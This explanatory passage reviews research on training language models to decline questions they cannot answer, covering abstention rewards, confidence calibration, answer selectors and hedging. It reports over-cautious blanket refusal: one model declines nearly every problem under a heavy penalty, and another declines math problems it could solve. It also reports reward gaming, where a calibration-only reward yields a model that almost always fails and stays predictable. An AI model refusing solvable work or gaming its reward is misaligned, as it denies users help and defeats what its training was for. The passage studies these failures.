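The models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL declined nearly the same share of questions, but the TruthRL model gave 11 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it was better at selecting which questions to decline. Compared with the untrained model, it gave more than 60% fewer wrong answers, and its accuracy was only about one point lower. With Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthRL removed nearly 80% of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about four points.

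Without retrieval, the TruthRL models scored below 0 in three of the eight combinations of model and question set, including both models on MuSiQue. Declining every question would have scored 0, so even after this training the models answered too many of the hardest questions.

### Choosing the reward for an abstention

The TruthRL researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns r points, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so p must be above (1 + r)/2. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with retrieval.

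| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per 100 questions and right answers by about one. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 but right answers by 6.1.

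Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best. Their test favors this result because it also gives abstentions 0 points. If each abstention earned half a point in the test, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score 51.6 per 100 questions, and the model trained with the neutral reward would score 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

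They also tried to improve the method by adding fixed labels. Before training, they identified the questions that the model failed in all 256 attempts, and then gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on those. This lowered the average score with retrieval from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model's abilities changed. The model may learn to answer a question it couldn't answer at the start, but the old label still rewards it for abstaining.

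### Rewarding accurate confidence

The methods so far train a model to answer or decline at one level of caution. A calibration reward has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and leaves the decision to whoever reads them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed the reward

c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened.

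If an answer's true probability of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, which gives an average reward of p². The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately.

A model would gain nothing by learning to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. It would avoid the penalty but earn 0, while any honestly rated answer with some chance of being right earns more on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this holds only if the penalty is limited. If the penalty were instead the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, an honestly rated answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer.

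The reward for correctness matters too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a reward labeled "Brier Score" on math problems, apparently without a separate correctness term. Qwen 3 4B ended up almost perfectly calibrated but solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Its results were easy to predict because it nearly always failed. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness term and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

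### From caution to blanket refusal

A heavy penalty for wrong answers can lead a model to stop answering altogether. In an experiment with school math problems, Bottman and Oblomkov gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". Because the model was initially right about 70% of the time, a penalty of 2.34 points for a wrong answer would have given answering and abstaining the same average score. Bottman and Oblomkov tried penalties above and below that value.

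| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, the model should at first have scored higher by declining every question. But training also made it better at math, and soon more than 75% of its answers were right, so answering became the better choice. With a penalty of 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77–80% before it stopped answering.

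At this highest penalty, the model declined to answer even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, so it hadn't learned to separate the problems it could solve from those it couldn't. One likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same reply to every problem, so making it more likely on hard problems also makes it more likely on easy ones. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all score the same, and training can no longer teach the model that answering would score higher.

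The model is small, and each penalty had only one or two runs. Still, the 9.38 penalty is close to the 9 points that Kalai and colleagues give for a 90% threshold. A penalty that is reasonable in a test can be too severe in a training reward for a model that is right only 70% of the time.

### Selecting answers with a separate model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The user states a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and an abstention scores 0, so answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above t.

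Their selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict whether an answer is right. They compared it with the original model's P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, adjusted to match its accuracy on 500 other questions. The table averages results for thresholds of 65% and 85%, which were not used in the reinforcement learning.

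| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | Natural Questions: answered | Natural Questions: wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Filter using adjusted P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

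On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Training each selector took about a third as long as a reinforcement-learning run. But the reinforcement-learning runs used only 504 questions, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning could achieve with more training.

All four versions of reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious than the prompt did. The ranking of the reward designs changed with the random seed, so it was unclear which worked best. The model did better with a reward that followed the stated threshold than with one that used a fixed threshold in two of three runs, and worse in the third.

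The stated threshold also had little effect on how often the models answered. Raising it from 65% to 85% lowered the share of TriviaQA questions they answered by only about two percentage points, and the drop was just as large when the training reward had ignored the threshold. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in each prompt, which helps only if models adjust their behavior in response.

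An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues gives clearer support for having some penalty for errors. They compared a reward that penalized wrong answers with one that gave a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. All three models scored better with the penalty on both question sets, but only one of the six results was better than declining to answer every question.

### Whether the habit carries over

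Terven and colleagues trained and adjusted their selector only on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, the answers it let through were wrong too often to be worth giving. At the 65% threshold, 45.7% of them were wrong, above the limit of 35%. At the 85% threshold, 33.8% were wrong, above the limit of 15%.

The selector still separated right answers from wrong ones on Natural Questions, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its confidence was too high for the new questions. An operator could correct this with a few hundred graded answers from the new set, but would first have to know that the questions had changed.

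Part of the shortfall comes from grading. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it matched an accepted answer exactly. They reviewed 150 replies from both sets and found 40 correct ones that this rule had marked wrong. After they corrected the errors they found, the selector's score on Natural Questions was so close to zero that they couldn't tell whether it was better or worse than always declining.

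Results on math, a subject far from the training questions, differed sharply between methods. The TruthRL researchers tested their models on grade-school problems after training them on CRAG's factual questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning, *TruthRL* version | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The model trained with a version of R-Tuning declined nearly all of the problems, although the untrained model could solve most of them. The R-Tuning model would have looked excellent on a test that included only questions that call for a refusal. The model trained with TruthRL kept its ability to solve the problems and made slightly fewer errors.

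Training for accurate confidence doesn't fully transfer to other kinds of questions either. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a Brier-score reward on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 15.7 points on new questions from those datasets and 33.3 points on grade-school math.

A model can also learn to decline one kind of unanswerable question better than another. *TIAR* (2026) tested an R-Tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of question from AbstentionBench. It reports F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the model answers questions it should decline or declines questions it should answer. The model scored 91.7 on questions whose answers nobody knows but only 56.0 on questions with false premises. Models without this training were also best at recognizing questions with unknown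 answers.

### Hedging, asking and handing over

A model can give its best answer and say how sure it is. This keeps information that a refusal would throw away and lets each reader decide how much confidence is enough. Yang and colleagues' results also favor hedging. When the training answers to known questions also expressed confidence in words, the model declined more of the questions it couldn't answer than it did when trained on apologies alone, and its accuracy was almost the same as the original model's.

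A hedge still states the answer, so a reader may remember a false birth date and forget the warning that came with it. The warning also has to be accurate, and Yang and colleagues didn't check whether their model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. R-Tuning offers only "sure" and "unsure", which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Later training could also remove the hedges, since reward models tend to score expressions of doubt below plain statements.

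If the user left something out, a question is more useful than a hedge or a refusal. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to respond to unanswerable questions by first declining to guess, then asking a clarifying question or naming the missing information. A useful reply to the owner who asked about a dog's prednisone dose would ask how much the dog weighs. Asking can't help if the user doesn't have the information either, as with a stranger's birthday. Asking for details the model doesn't need also wastes the user's time, much as a false abstention does.

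A model that declines a question can also hand it over to another system or a person. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives the model a special token that stops its reasoning at any point and either passes the question on or refuses it. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues had added an "I don't know" token in 2024 to represent a model's uncertainty. In the 2026 design, stopping earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, stopping is the better choice when the chance of success is below that reward. The developer can set the reward higher when the question goes to an expert who usually finds the answer than when the model simply refuses.
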